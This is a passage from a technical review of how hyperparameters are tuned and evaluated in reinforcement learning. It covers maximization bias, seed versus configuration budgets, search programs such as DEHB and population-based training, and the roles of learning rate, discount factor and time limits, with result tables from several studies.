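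All four algorithms performed worse under the benchmark than under per-environment tuning, by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some simulated experiments. The tile-coding algorithms lost the most, which Patterson and colleagues attribute to their larger grids, because these gave per-environment tuning more settings to choose from in each environment. But the benchmark was less prone to wrong choices. With ten or fewer tuning seeds, DQN's regret, measured against the best choice available to each procedure, was several times larger under per-environment tuning.

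Patterson and colleagues then used the benchmark to settle a dispute about DDPG, which explores by adding random noise to its actions. The original version used noise that changed gradually from step to step, while later versions drew new noise at each step. They tried 36 configurations with three tuning seeds on 28 simulated control tasks, and ran the chosen configuration 30 times on each task. The two kinds of noise did about equally well overall. Gradually changing noise scored higher on 10 of the 28 tasks, but by a large margin on only one.

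One shortcut is to tune on a few environments and report results on all of them, as Atari researchers have done by tuning on five of 57 games. In the simulation, tuning on two random environments with three seeds gave the correct order in about 40% of simulated papers. Most of the errors swapped Q-learning and ESARSA. DQN's average on the moon-landing task was almost unpredictable, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

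Even when hyperparameters were tuned on four of the six environments with 100 seeds, Q-learning and ESARSA could not be reliably separated in the simulated papers, and the extra seeds took more computation than omitting two environments saved. A configuration that suits a few environments may be a bad one for the rest.

Patterson and colleagues admit that even with the full benchmark, a laboratory with more computing power can gain an advantage over the baselines by tuning its own algorithm in several rounds.

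### Resampling the runs of a single study

An ordinary research group doesn't have 250 runs per configuration, but it can resample the runs it has. The 2023 guide describes one way to do this, bootstrapped two-stage tuning (see the previous section). The experimenter redraws each configuration's runs many times, records the highest configuration average each time, and reports the mean and spread of those highest averages.

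Repeating a search over 48 configurations a hundred times, with ten new seeds per configuration each time, takes 48,000 runs, while resampling the results of a single search takes only 480. Patterson and colleagues suggest that ten runs per configuration may be enough, though a study of each configuration's performance would need 30, because the spread already reflects the uncertainty about all the configurations.

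They present the procedure as a correction for maximization bias, but they report no experiment that tests it, and it can make the overstatement larger. With fifty equally good configurations, ten runs each and a standard deviation of 10 between runs, the highest average overstates the true mean by 7.1 points. Redrawing the runs adds almost as much noise again to each average, so the mean of the resampled maxima, which the procedure reports, is about 9.8 points too high.

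The correction suggested earlier would score each winner on the runs left out of its draw, on average only 3.5 of its ten.

### Splitting a budget between configurations and seeds

Resampling studies estimate how many seeds a fixed grid needs, but an experimenter with a fixed budget also has to decide how large the grid should be. Omi and colleagues (2026) provide relevant data on this choice. They trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets, usually with 200 configurations for each algorithm-dataset pair.

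The earlier finding that scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of these pairings probably overstates how much settings matter. Judging by the numbers of trained agents, each configuration was run only once, so the variation across configurations includes variation from the seed. Even if settings alone produced only half as much spread as seeds, the measured spread across configurations would be about 12% larger than the spread across seeds.

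Still, a search that covers few configurations can waste most of its seeds. Suppose the budget is 300 runs, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, and the configurations' true means have a standard deviation of 20. By the formulas in the previous section, testing ten configurations with thirty seeds each yields a winner whose true mean is 31 points above the grid average, compared with 48 points for a hundred configurations with three seeds each.

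Extra seeds help more when only similar configurations are left, as in the best quarter of the searches by Omi and colleagues. Among ten configurations whose true means have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner with three seeds each is on average 5.0 points better than the group. With thirty seeds each, it is 7.2 points better, and always picking the truly best one would give 7.7. A sensible plan is therefore to search widely with few seeds, run more seeds on the best quarter, and keep separate test seeds for the final choice.

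Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 configurations as a practical compromise. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, most of the improvement in the best score came within that range. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to stabilize, so a search may find good settings well before it supports a fair comparison. On Atari games, by contrast, the ranking became fairly stable after 10 to 25 configurations, while the best score kept rising. Some of that rise may be maximization bias.

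Omi and colleagues scored each algorithm by the average of its best quarter of configurations, to rely less on a single lucky run. They compared the resulting ranking with one from separate runs on five seeds, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On the continuous-control tasks, tau was 0.94 when they summarized performance by the interquartile mean and 0.83 when they used the average shortfall from expert performance.

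Omi and colleagues also resampled the 57 continuous-control datasets, drawing 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and finding the leading algorithm in each subset. The winner differed from that of the full collection under both summaries in 25% of subsets with 10 datasets, 15% with 20, and about 10% with 25. By searching through the subsets, they found collections of 10 to 12 datasets that put three different algorithms first, each by a clear margin. A well-known earlier paper used 12 datasets in its continuous-control evaluation, so datasets can be selected to favour a particular algorithm even in a benchmark of normal size and after thorough tuning.

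## Training experiments: tuned settings tested on new seeds

Resampling reuses stored runs, so it can only simulate a search over a fixed set of configurations. In a training experiment, researchers run a real search program, retrain the chosen configuration on seeds that the search never used, and compare its score on those seeds with its score in the search.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu report a detailed experiment of this kind in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They used PPO, DQN and SAC on seven tasks: Acrobot, another pendulum task, two grid worlds and three simulated robots. They first varied one hyperparameter at a time, with five seeds per value. The worst value was within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually mattered most, but which ones depended on the environment, so they advise tuning many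 at once. Their full search space had 11 hyperparameters for PPO, 9 for DQN and 7 for SAC. Learning rates ranged from 0.000001 to 0.1, and they kept the discount factor fixed.

### How the search programs work

Grid search covers a space of this size poorly. A grid of 64 configurations allows eight values each for two hyperparameters, four for three, or two for six. A grid also repeats each value, so if only the learning rate matters, an 8 × 8 grid tests eight learning rates, while 64 random draws test 64.

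Random search draws configurations at random from the allowed ranges, trains each for the full length and keeps the one with the best score.

DEHB saves compute by training many configurations for a small fraction of the full length and moving only the best on to longer runs. Later rounds start from new configurations made by combining earlier ones. If the short runs last a tenth of the full length, ten of them use as much compute as one full run. This approach works when early scores predict late ones. Eimer and colleagues found that good settings usually led from early on, but in the lifelong-learning experiment by Mesbahi and colleagues, tuning on short runs gave a learning rate that was too high.

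Population-based training trains a group of agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, including their network weights, and changes the copies' settings. This produces a schedule of settings instead of a single configuration. Two later versions, PB2 and BGT, choose the new settings with a statistical model of past results. In these experiments, both replaced the worst eighth of the agents at each of 20 intervals. The winning agent's score may therefore be partly due to weights inherited from agents with other settings, and a new run that follows the same schedule does not inherit any weights.

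### Scores on the tuning seeds and on new seeds

Eimer and colleagues gave each search a budget of ten full runs and repeated it five times. They tuned on 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds and then tested each chosen configuration on new seeds (five according to the text, ten according to the table of results). In Acrobot, an agent loses one point per step until it swings the pendulum high enough, and an episode stops after 500 steps. The PPO scores below count the points lost, so lower is better and a score near 500 means failure.

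| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, test | Random search, tuning | Random search, test | PB2, tuning | PB2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 | 305.3 | 353.7 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 301.2 | 411.3 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 | 228.5 | 471.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 | 404.9 | 474.4 |

With one tuning seed, DEHB got the best tuning score of the three programs, 70.6, but the settings it chose did almost five times worse on new seeds. Comparing that tuning score with random search's test score of 136.8 would have wrongly ranked DEHB ahead. In the talk slides *Hyperparameters in RL and How to Tune Them*, Eimer puts the largest loss on test seeds at a factor of eight, but the paper contains a few larger ones. On the other pendulum task, where lower is also better, PB2's score went from 77.8 on one tuning seed to 840.7 on the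 test seeds.

In the one-seed row, random search and DEHB may have tuned different sets of hyperparameters. Random search's tuning scores, 77.8 on Acrobot and 88.6 on Pendulum, match the paper's results for tuning the learning rate alone (78 and 89), not those for the full search space (83 and 144). DEHB's scores match the full-space results. If random search changed only the learning rate and left ten other settings at sensible defaults, it had fewer ways to choose bad settings.

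### Why more tuning seeds did not always help

Tuning on more seeds did not always improve test scores, although it should make a lucky choice less likely. Going from one seed to three improved random search's test scores on both tasks but worsened DEHB's on Acrobot. On Pendulum, all three programs did much worse with five tuning seeds than with three. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder.

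Counting every seed against the budget would explain this, since a budget of ten runs with five seeds per configuration covers only two configurations. Eimer and colleagues do not state how they counted. But in their larger experiments, PB2 trained 16 or 64 agents to match budgets of 16 and 64 runs, and every setting used five seeds, which suggests that the budget did not include the extra seeds. In that case, more tuning seeds meant more compute for the same number of configurations, and the choices should have improved on average.

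A few very bad settings can explain some of the decline. With five tuning seeds, random search on Pendulum had a mean test score of 397.8 and a standard deviation of 485.5 across the five searches. Four searches near 155 and one near 1,370, for example, would produce that mean and standard deviation.

Bad luck with seeds is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The configurations DEHB chose using five seeds on Acrobot averaged 79.3 in tuning, so they must have succeeded on all five tuning seeds. They averaged 465.1 in testing, so nearly every test run failed. If a configuration succeeds on exactly 5 of 15 seeds, the chance that those five are the tuning seeds is 1 in 3,003. A search over a hundred configurations would seldom find such a case, yet all five DEHB searches seem to have found something close to one. Something besides the seeds probably differed between tuning and testing. DEHB's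 use of short runs could be the cause, but random search trains at full length and failed similarly on Pendulum. The experiment is a good reason to retrain on new seeds, but its gaps can't be treated as a measure of maximization bias alone.

appliedAI's *Hyperparameters in RL and How to Tune Them*, an online review of the paper, questions the use of the mean over tuning seeds, because scores vary most among configurations of middling quality. It suggests the interquartile mean, though that can hide the occasional failures that a tuning procedure most needs to detect.

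### Small searches against a hand-tuned baseline

Eimer and colleagues then moved to harder tasks. They tuned PPO on three simulated robots and IDAAC, a later algorithm, on three video games with randomly generated levels. The baselines were the published hand-tuned settings. The IDAAC settings came from a search of 810 runs, while nobody reported how the robot settings were found. The new searches had budgets of 16 or 64 runs. Each search ran three times with five tuning seeds, and ten new seeds gave these average scores (higher is better):

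| Task | Hand-tuned | DEHB, 16 | DEHB, 64 | Random search, 16 | Random search, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot) | 3,448 | 4,288 | 4,696 | 5,165 | 669 |
| Halfcheetah (robot) | 6,904 | 4,928 | 8,039 | 3,646 | 950 |
| Humanoid (robot) | 3,235 | 3,167 | 5,205 | 753 | 325 |
| Bigfish (game) | 6.8 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Climber (game) | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Plunder (game) | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |

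With 64 runs, DEHB had a higher average than the baseline on all three robots but on only one of the three games. Eimer and colleagues still rank DEHB higher overall on the games too, because they count scores within one standard deviation of the best as ties. That rule is generous with three searches per cell. The games were also a slightly unfair test for the search programs, because the search range for one of the 14 hyperparameters was 1 to 5, while the hand-tuned values were 32 on Bigfish and 8 on Plunder.

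The saving in compute may be smaller than it looks. A budget of 64 settings is less than a twelfth of 810, but if each setting was run on five seeds, the search took 320 training runs. The search then used about 40% as many runs, not less than a twelfth, unless the 810 also leaves out repeated seeds.

On new seeds, random search did worse with 64 runs than with 16 on every task. On Ant, its tuning score rose from 2,515 to 6,344 while its test score fell from 5,165 to 669. Eimer and colleagues call this overfitting to the tuning seeds. But under the normal model described earlier, trying more configurations raises both the winner's true mean and the amount by which its tuning score overstates that mean. The true mean can fall if the extra configurations include unstable ones that occasionally score very high, which the earlier sweeps did find. With only three searches per budget, much of the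 drop could also be due to chance. The population-based programs also did poorly. PB2 with 16 agents scored 26.1 on Bigfish in tuning and 3.4 on new seeds, and BGT found almost nothing that worked on the robots.

### More configurations or more seeds for each

Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, directly tested how to divide a fixed number of runs. They tuned four hyperparameters of PPO on Cartpole and two on a pendulum swing-up task. Each search could train 100 agents, enough to try 100 configurations once each, about 33 three times each, or 20 five times each. They then trained the winning configuration on 20 seeds. They repeated the whole search 40 times on Cartpole and 15 times on the pendulum.

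Besides random search, they tried Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next configuration. The usual rule, expected improvement, looks for settings likely to beat the best score yet, which may have been a lucky run. Noisy expected improvement allows for this by treating the earlier scores as uncertain. Higher is better on both tasks:

| Method | Seeds per configuration | Cartpole, 25 runs | Cartpole, 100 runs | Pendulum, 25 runs | Pendulum, 100 runs |
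|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 112.0 | 139.1 | −481.8 | −449.3 |
| Random search | 3 | 85.6 | 123.0 | −546.1 | −490.2 |
| Random search | 5 | 69.6 | 105.7 | −694.0 | −444.6 |
| Expected improvement | 1 | 136.5 | 148.5 | −497.2 | −467.5 |
| Expected improvement | 3 | 93.7 | 151.9 | −553.1 | −436.9 |
| Noisy expected improvement | 1 | 149.7 | 158.3 | −474.7 | −387.3 |

Hertel and colleagues conclude that repeating runs does not help. The results in the table support this for 25 runs, where every method did better with one seed per configuration. With 100 runs, the results are mixed. Expected improvement did slightly better with three seeds on both tasks, and random search did slightly better with five seeds on the pendulum. These differences are small, and the results overlapped heavily. This pattern matches the budget calculations in the previous section.

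Noisy expected improvement performed best on both tasks without repeating any configuration. Its model pools information from similar configurations, so a lucky score counts for less if those configurations did badly. Successive halving, which stops weak runs early much as DEHB does, did worse than plain random search on both tasks with 100 runs.

All of these numbers come from new runs of the winner, so they leave out the inflation of its tuning score.

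Later work no longer runs every configuration on the same number of seeds. In *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, Che, Tseng and colleagues model both the mean and the spread of each configuration's scores, and decide during the search which configurations to run again. Their objective also penalizes a large spread, so a reliable configuration can rank above one with a slightly higher mean. They report better efficiency and better final settings across a wide range of environments. Rerunning configurations selectively fits the earlier advice, based on data from Omi and colleagues, to save repeated runs for the best configurations.

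Some experimenters have the compute to run many configurations and many seeds. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) tunes every method with 30 trials of 20 seeds each, then tests the chosen settings with 100 new runs on three control tasks and 50 on a fourth. The search stops a trial early if its score falls below the median of earlier trials. The new method gets the same number of trials as the baselines, although it has two more hyperparameters to tune.

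### A search whose finalists moved in both directions

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, November 2026) reports a search for a bonus reward that would help PPO solve grid-world puzzles. Twelve numbers, such as how much an agent receives for picking up an object, define the bonus. The experimenter fixes them before training, like any hyperparameter. New seeds lowered some scores and raised others.

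Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, a program that draws new candidates from the region where earlier ones did well. Each tried 120 candidates on two tasks, with three seeds per task. The three best candidates from each program then ran on ten new seeds per task. The score averages the success rate over the whole of training, from 0 to 1:

| Program and candidate | Search score, 3 seeds | New score, 10 seeds |
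|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

Every CMA-ES finalist ranked ahead of every random-search finalist during the search, but the order reversed on the new seeds. Maximization bias predicts the drop in the CMA-ES finalists' scores, but the random-search finalists were also the best of 120 noisy averages, so their scores should have dropped too. Metoyer offers another explanation, that the new seeds may have been easier or harder than the old ones, and adds that differences between processors contributed some noise, but the study tested neither.

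Chance may account for part of the pattern. Judging by the spread between seeds in Metoyer's final evaluation, the difference between a three-seed score and a ten-seed score has a standard error of about 0.05 or 0.06, so two of the three rises are well within the noise. The three falls are also not independent, because candidates 92 and 94 came from the same round of CMA-ES, and all candidates in a round used the same seeds.

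Metoyer kept the best finalist from each program and ran both on 20 more seeds per task. Averaged over the two training tasks, the CMA-ES winner scored 0.593, almost the same as before, while the random-search winner dropped from 0.632 to 0.581. The random-search winner's earlier ten-seed score had been used to choose it from three finalists, so it was also a selection score. The two winners did not differ reliably on these tasks. On a third task that neither search had used, the CMA-ES winner scored clearly higher, 0.457 against 0.298.

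### Milder effects in supervised learning

Performance usually drops less in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that the effect is typically mild, but in about 10% of cases the chosen configuration did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks. They drew 30 random configurations for each of eight model types per benchmark, and repeated this 30 times with new data splits. They compared choosing configurations by validation score with choosing them by test score. Choosing by test score inflated the results, but often by less than the variation between data splits. The ranking of model types hardly changed when they were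 all tuned the same way.

This result does not carry over to choosing and reporting on the same seeds in reinforcement learning. Fregonara and colleagues scored each trained network on both sets, so a network that had been lucky in training was lucky on both. They even tuned the seed. In reinforcement learning, a new seed means a new agent, so that luck does not carry over. They also gave every model type 30 configurations, and they warn that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data.

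### How much of a score comes from tuning

A score on new seeds does not measure how much the algorithm depended on its tuning. Adkins and colleagues' sensitivity measure, described earlier, takes the score with hyperparameters tuned separately for each environment and subtracts the score of the best configuration shared across environments. They tested plain PPO and six variants on five simulated robots, with five values for each of four hyperparameters.

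Three of the variants rescale the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. People often recommend such rescaling because it should make tuning easier. Only these three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. For the common version, which rescales within each small batch of data, the score rose more than the sensitivity. For the other two, which divide by a running estimate of the spread of returns, the sensitivity rose more than the score. None of the six variants both raised the score and lowered the sensitivity.

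Another measure counts how many hyperparameters must be tuned separately for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Two equally sensitive algorithms can differ on this measure, since one may need a single hyperparameter tuned and the other a dozen. The ranking of plain PPO and one of its variants changed with the number of hyperparameters tuned. Tuning only the learning rate can therefore favour a different algorithm than tuning every hyperparameter would.

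The sensitivity measure needs many seeds because noise inflates it. It takes a separate maximum in each environment, and noise raises these maxima more than it raises the single maximum of the averages that the measure subtracts. If all 625 configurations performed equally well and normalized scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds, the measure would still be about 0.20 with three seeds, and 0.02 with the 200 that Adkins and colleagues used. They also excluded any configuration that failed numerically in more than 10% of its runs, and averaged the others over the runs that did not fail. Both choices could make an algorithm look less sensitive than it is. A set of easy environments would have the same effect.

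### Whether good settings carry over

How well an algorithm's settings work can depend on the amount of training data. In a well-known case from Atari games, a method called SiMPLe beat Rainbow when both had only 100,000 actions to learn from, but Rainbow beat SiMPLe after other researchers retuned it for that budget. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, used the retuned Rainbow and a variant of DQN to study when good settings carry over. They trained about 108,000 agents on 26 games, with five seeds per setting, using either 100,000 or 10 million actions.

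Their score measures how much the ranking of a hyperparameter's values changes between situations. For each value, they subtract the best rank from the worst and divide by the number of values minus one, then average the results over all values. Suppose a hyperparameter has three values. Over five games, the first value ranks 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, the second ranks 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, and the third ranks 3, 2, 2, 2, 1. The ranks move by 2, 1 and 2 places. Dividing by 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 1, so the score is their average, 0.83. A score of 0 means the ranking never changes. Values whose error ranges overlap share ranks, so small differences count for less.

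Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that good settings mostly carry over between the two algorithms, mostly do not between data budgets, and do not between games. Part of this pattern comes from how the score works, because ranks have more chances to change across 26 games than between two algorithms. Three values ranked at random, without ties, would score 0.44 on average between two algorithms and almost exactly 1 across 26 games. Because random rankings would average 0.44, the scores between algorithms, which were all below 0.5, are weak evidence of agreement.

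The individual cases are more convincing. With little data, updating the network after every action worked best, but with a hundred times more data, updating after every sixth action was substantially better. For the DQN variant, a batch size of 4 was the best in four games and the worst in nearly all the others. In Gopher, the retuned Rainbow scored about 28 times higher with one-step updates than with the standard ten-step ones.

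Later studies found similar limits. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) tuned several algorithms on small tasks based on the online game Agar.io and found no setting that worked well on all of them, although DQN lost little performance when settings tuned on one task were used on another. The study was limited to three seeds per configuration, so some of the differences may be noise. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) trained agents in one robot simulator and tested them in another. Settings mattered a great deal for a running robot and much less for a simple pendulum. Outside reinforcement learning, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) compared the best 5% of configurations across nine training tasks and found learning-rate ranges that did not overlap, so no single learning rate could be near the best on all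 nine.

Choosing settings that look robust on familiar data does not reliably improve results on new data. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) used two image benchmarks to design a rule that favors configurations with steady scores across different kinds of images, then froze the rule and tested it on two new benchmarks. The rule did better on 5 of 14 test domains and worse on 9, with an average gain of 0.1 percentage points and an interval from −0.7 to +1.0.

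*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends separating environments as the two-stage procedure separates seeds, by developing an algorithm on one set and comparing it with others only on another. Experiments often do this only in part. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tuned every method on four seeds and reported results on ten new ones. On one benchmark, it tuned on two of the five tasks in each group and used the same settings for all five, so the reported results include tasks that were used for tuning, though with new seeds.

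## Learning rate, discount factor and episode length are different kinds of setting

The learning rate changes how an agent learns but not what its score means, so a search can try several values and keep the one with the best score. The discount factor can also be a setting of the learning algorithm, but sometimes it defines the goal. The episode length is usually part of the task, so changing it changes the problem. A search over all three may therefore compare scores from different problems.

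### Learning rate

In the simplest form of training, as François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each update changes the network's weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ − α∇L,

where L is the error on the data, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and α is the learning rate. Take a single weight whose best value is 0 and whose error is cθ²/2. The gradient is cθ, so each update multiplies the weight by 1 − αc. With c = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 covers 90% of the distance to the best value in 22 updates, while a rate of 0.001 needs about 2,300. Above 2, every update overshoots by more than the distance that was left, and the weight runs away. With c = 100, that happens above 0.02. The range of usable rates therefore depends on the shape of the error, which differs between algorithms, networks and tasks.

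Ratios matter much more than differences here. Going from 0.001 to 0.002 halves the training time in this example, but adding the same amount to 0.1 changes almost nothing, so experimenters search on a logarithmic scale. If a program drew values evenly from the range that Eimer and colleagues searched, 0.000001 to 0.1, 90% would lie above 0.01 and one in a thousand below 0.0001. On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten gets a fifth of the draws. Patterson and colleagues describe powers of 2 as a common choice in the 2023 guide.

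They also explain how to read the resulting curve. If performance rises smoothly to a peak and falls on the other side, the range was probably right. If the best value is the lowest or highest one tested, the true best may be that value or one outside the range, so the range should be extended until performance drops on both sides. If the peak is sharp and narrow, more values should be tested around it, because a coarse grid can make an algorithm look more sensitive than it is. In a comparison, these faults do the most harm when they affect the baseline, because a best value at the edge of the range means the baseline's reported score may be too low.

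Giving two algorithms the same learning rate favors whichever one the rate was tuned for. The same rate can produce very different weight changes in each. Optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, rescale the gradient in different ways, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* cites a study in which DQN improved significantly after a change of optimizer alone. The size of the rewards also matters. DQN's designers clipped all Atari rewards to the range from −1 to 1, partly so that one learning rate could work for every game, but as a result the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the learning rate separately for each algorithm.

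### What the discount factor does

With discount factor γ, a reward k steps away has weight γᵏ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which people call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.90, 25 steps at 0.96 and 100 steps at 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, since they have more than a third of the total weight in all three cases.

Changing the discount factor γ can change which behavior is best. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 2. At γ = 0.90 the later reward is worth 0.70, so the agent should take the 1. At γ = 0.96 it is worth 1.33, so the agent should wait. Each choice is optimal for its value of γ, and the algorithm provides no basis for deciding which value is right.

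*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, says that the discount factor γ should ideally come from the task, as it does for an investor facing a known interest rate. In practice, researchers often lower γ to make training more stable, even when the task involves no discounting. A higher γ also requires more computation. According to *EVAL* (2025), computation grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.90 to 0.99 increases it about tenfold.

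### Why a lower value can train a better agent

An agent can do better on the long-term goal by training with a shorter horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this by separating two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and is used to measure how good the final behavior is. The guidance factor is the one the planning program uses to find that behavior.

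Jiang and colleagues study an agent that estimates a model of its environment from limited data, then plans as if the model were exact. They hold the rewards fixed, let the rules of movement between states vary, and count how many policies (complete plans that assign an action to every state) could be optimal. If there are no ties, a guidance factor of 0 leaves only one, which always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. The count never falls as the factor rises. With ten states and two actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. More candidates give the planner more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model. This is similar to the maximization bias in a hyperparameter search, where the choice is among configurations instead of policies.

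A short horizon also causes a loss, because the agent neglects later rewards. Jiang and colleagues prove that this loss is at most the largest reward times the difference between the two effective horizons. With discount factors of 0.99 for evaluation and 0.90 for guidance, that is 100 − 10 = 90 times the largest reward, out of a possible total of 100 times. The bound is too loose for choosing a guidance factor, but it shows why the best one rises with the amount of data, because more data reduces the model's errors without changing the loss from neglecting later rewards.

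Jiang and colleagues found the same in experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, where they scored every policy with an evaluation factor of 0.99. The data came from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions each. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Choosing the factor by cross-validation, which plans on one part of the data and scores on the rest, came close to the best fixed value for each amount of data. These were tiny problems with very little data, so the results don't show which factor would suit a simulated robot.

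Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower factor does inside a common learning rule. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state, meaning the discounted return it expects from there. After a reward r and a move to state s′, it shifts V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). If γₑ is the higher factor that the task calls for, a little algebra gives

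r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)].

Apart from its last term, the bracket is the ordinary error under γₑ with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls every estimate towards zero, so it is a regularizer, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.90, training with the lower factor is the same as training with the higher one after cutting the learning rate by 9%, raising the rewards by 10% and adding a pull of 0.1 times the current estimate. Changing the discount factor therefore also changes the learning rate slightly, which is a reason to search the two together.

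Amit and colleagues tested the idea with TD3, a successor of DDPG, on simulated robots. They allowed at most 200,000 steps of experience, ran 20 seeds for each value of the discount factor γ, and scored each final agent by its undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. Values around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with fewer steps. In separate tests on small grid worlds, lowering γ helped less when the data covered some states far more often than others, and when the agent moved quickly between all parts of the environment. Results differed a good deal between robots, and Amit and colleagues advise a grid search for each environment and amount of data.

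High discount factors can also fail because they make learning unstable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a variant of DQN learned to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search program while the program ran. The learned policies got worse as the discount factor γ rose, even though larger values should have helped with the long runs. The default of 0.99 with a modified reward gave the fastest and steadiest learning.

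### Scoring every algorithm by one measure

If γ is only a training tool, an experimenter may search over it freely but must score every configuration with a measure that doesn't depend on γ. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step indefinitely. Its discounted return is 10 at γ = 0.90 and 25 at γ = 0.96, even though its behavior is the same. A search that scored each configuration by its own discounted return would therefore favor the largest γ when rewards are positive and the smallest when they are negative.

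*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* therefore recommends reporting both the discount factors used in training, which may differ between algorithms, and the one used in evaluation, which must be the same for all. Atari researchers already report undiscounted returns, which corresponds to an evaluation discount factor of 1, though few say so explicitly. For tasks that don't themselves include discounting, Patterson and colleagues likewise advise scoring the undiscounted return and treating any discounting the agent adds as part of its internal workings.

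Sometimes, however, the score should be discounted. In one of the guide's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the end of a maze and nothing before. If the task has a discount factor of 0.99, a route of 15 steps scores 0.86 and a route of 17 steps scores 0.84. Without discounting, every agent that reaches the end scores 1, even one that takes a thousand steps. The discount factor in this task encodes a preference for short routes, so it belongs in the score, and tuning it would make no sense.

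### True endings and time limits

An episode can end because something final has happened, such as a robot falling over, or because it has reached the experimenter's time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that learning algorithms need to handle these two cases differently, and that a time limit can be either part of the task or only a convenience for training.

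Sometimes the time limit is there only so that the agent can restart from varied positions while it learns a task that has no end. The learning target for the last step should then include the estimated value of the state the agent had reached when time ran out. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap. In the earlier example of 1 point per step at γ = 0.96, every state is worth 25, so the correct target for the last state is 1 + 0.96 × 25 = 25. A program that treats the timeout as a true ending uses a target of 1. The same state then has a target of 25 on most visits and 1 on others, and the agent learns a value in between.

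In other tasks the time limit is part of the task itself, and the agent must collect as much reward as it can before time runs out. Pardo and colleagues argue that such an agent must be able to observe the remaining time. In one of their examples, an agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump and earn a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn if it can't observe the remaining time.

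Both corrections made large differences. On a set of simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, PPO did considerably better when its input included the remaining time. The gap was widest at γ = 1, where ordinary PPO often failed completely. A grid search on ordinary PPO would have rejected γ = 1, although the failures came from the missing time input. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an agent given the remaining time in 300-step episodes learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance, and fell. An agent that instead counted value beyond the time limit trained on episodes of only 200 steps and could then hop for at least a million steps.

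How a program handles timeouts can determine which other settings look good. In a grid world with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that a large store of past experience badly slows learning. Once the program handled timeouts correctly, the size of the store hardly mattered. An experimenter who tuned that size without fixing the timeouts would have been compensating for the timeout error.

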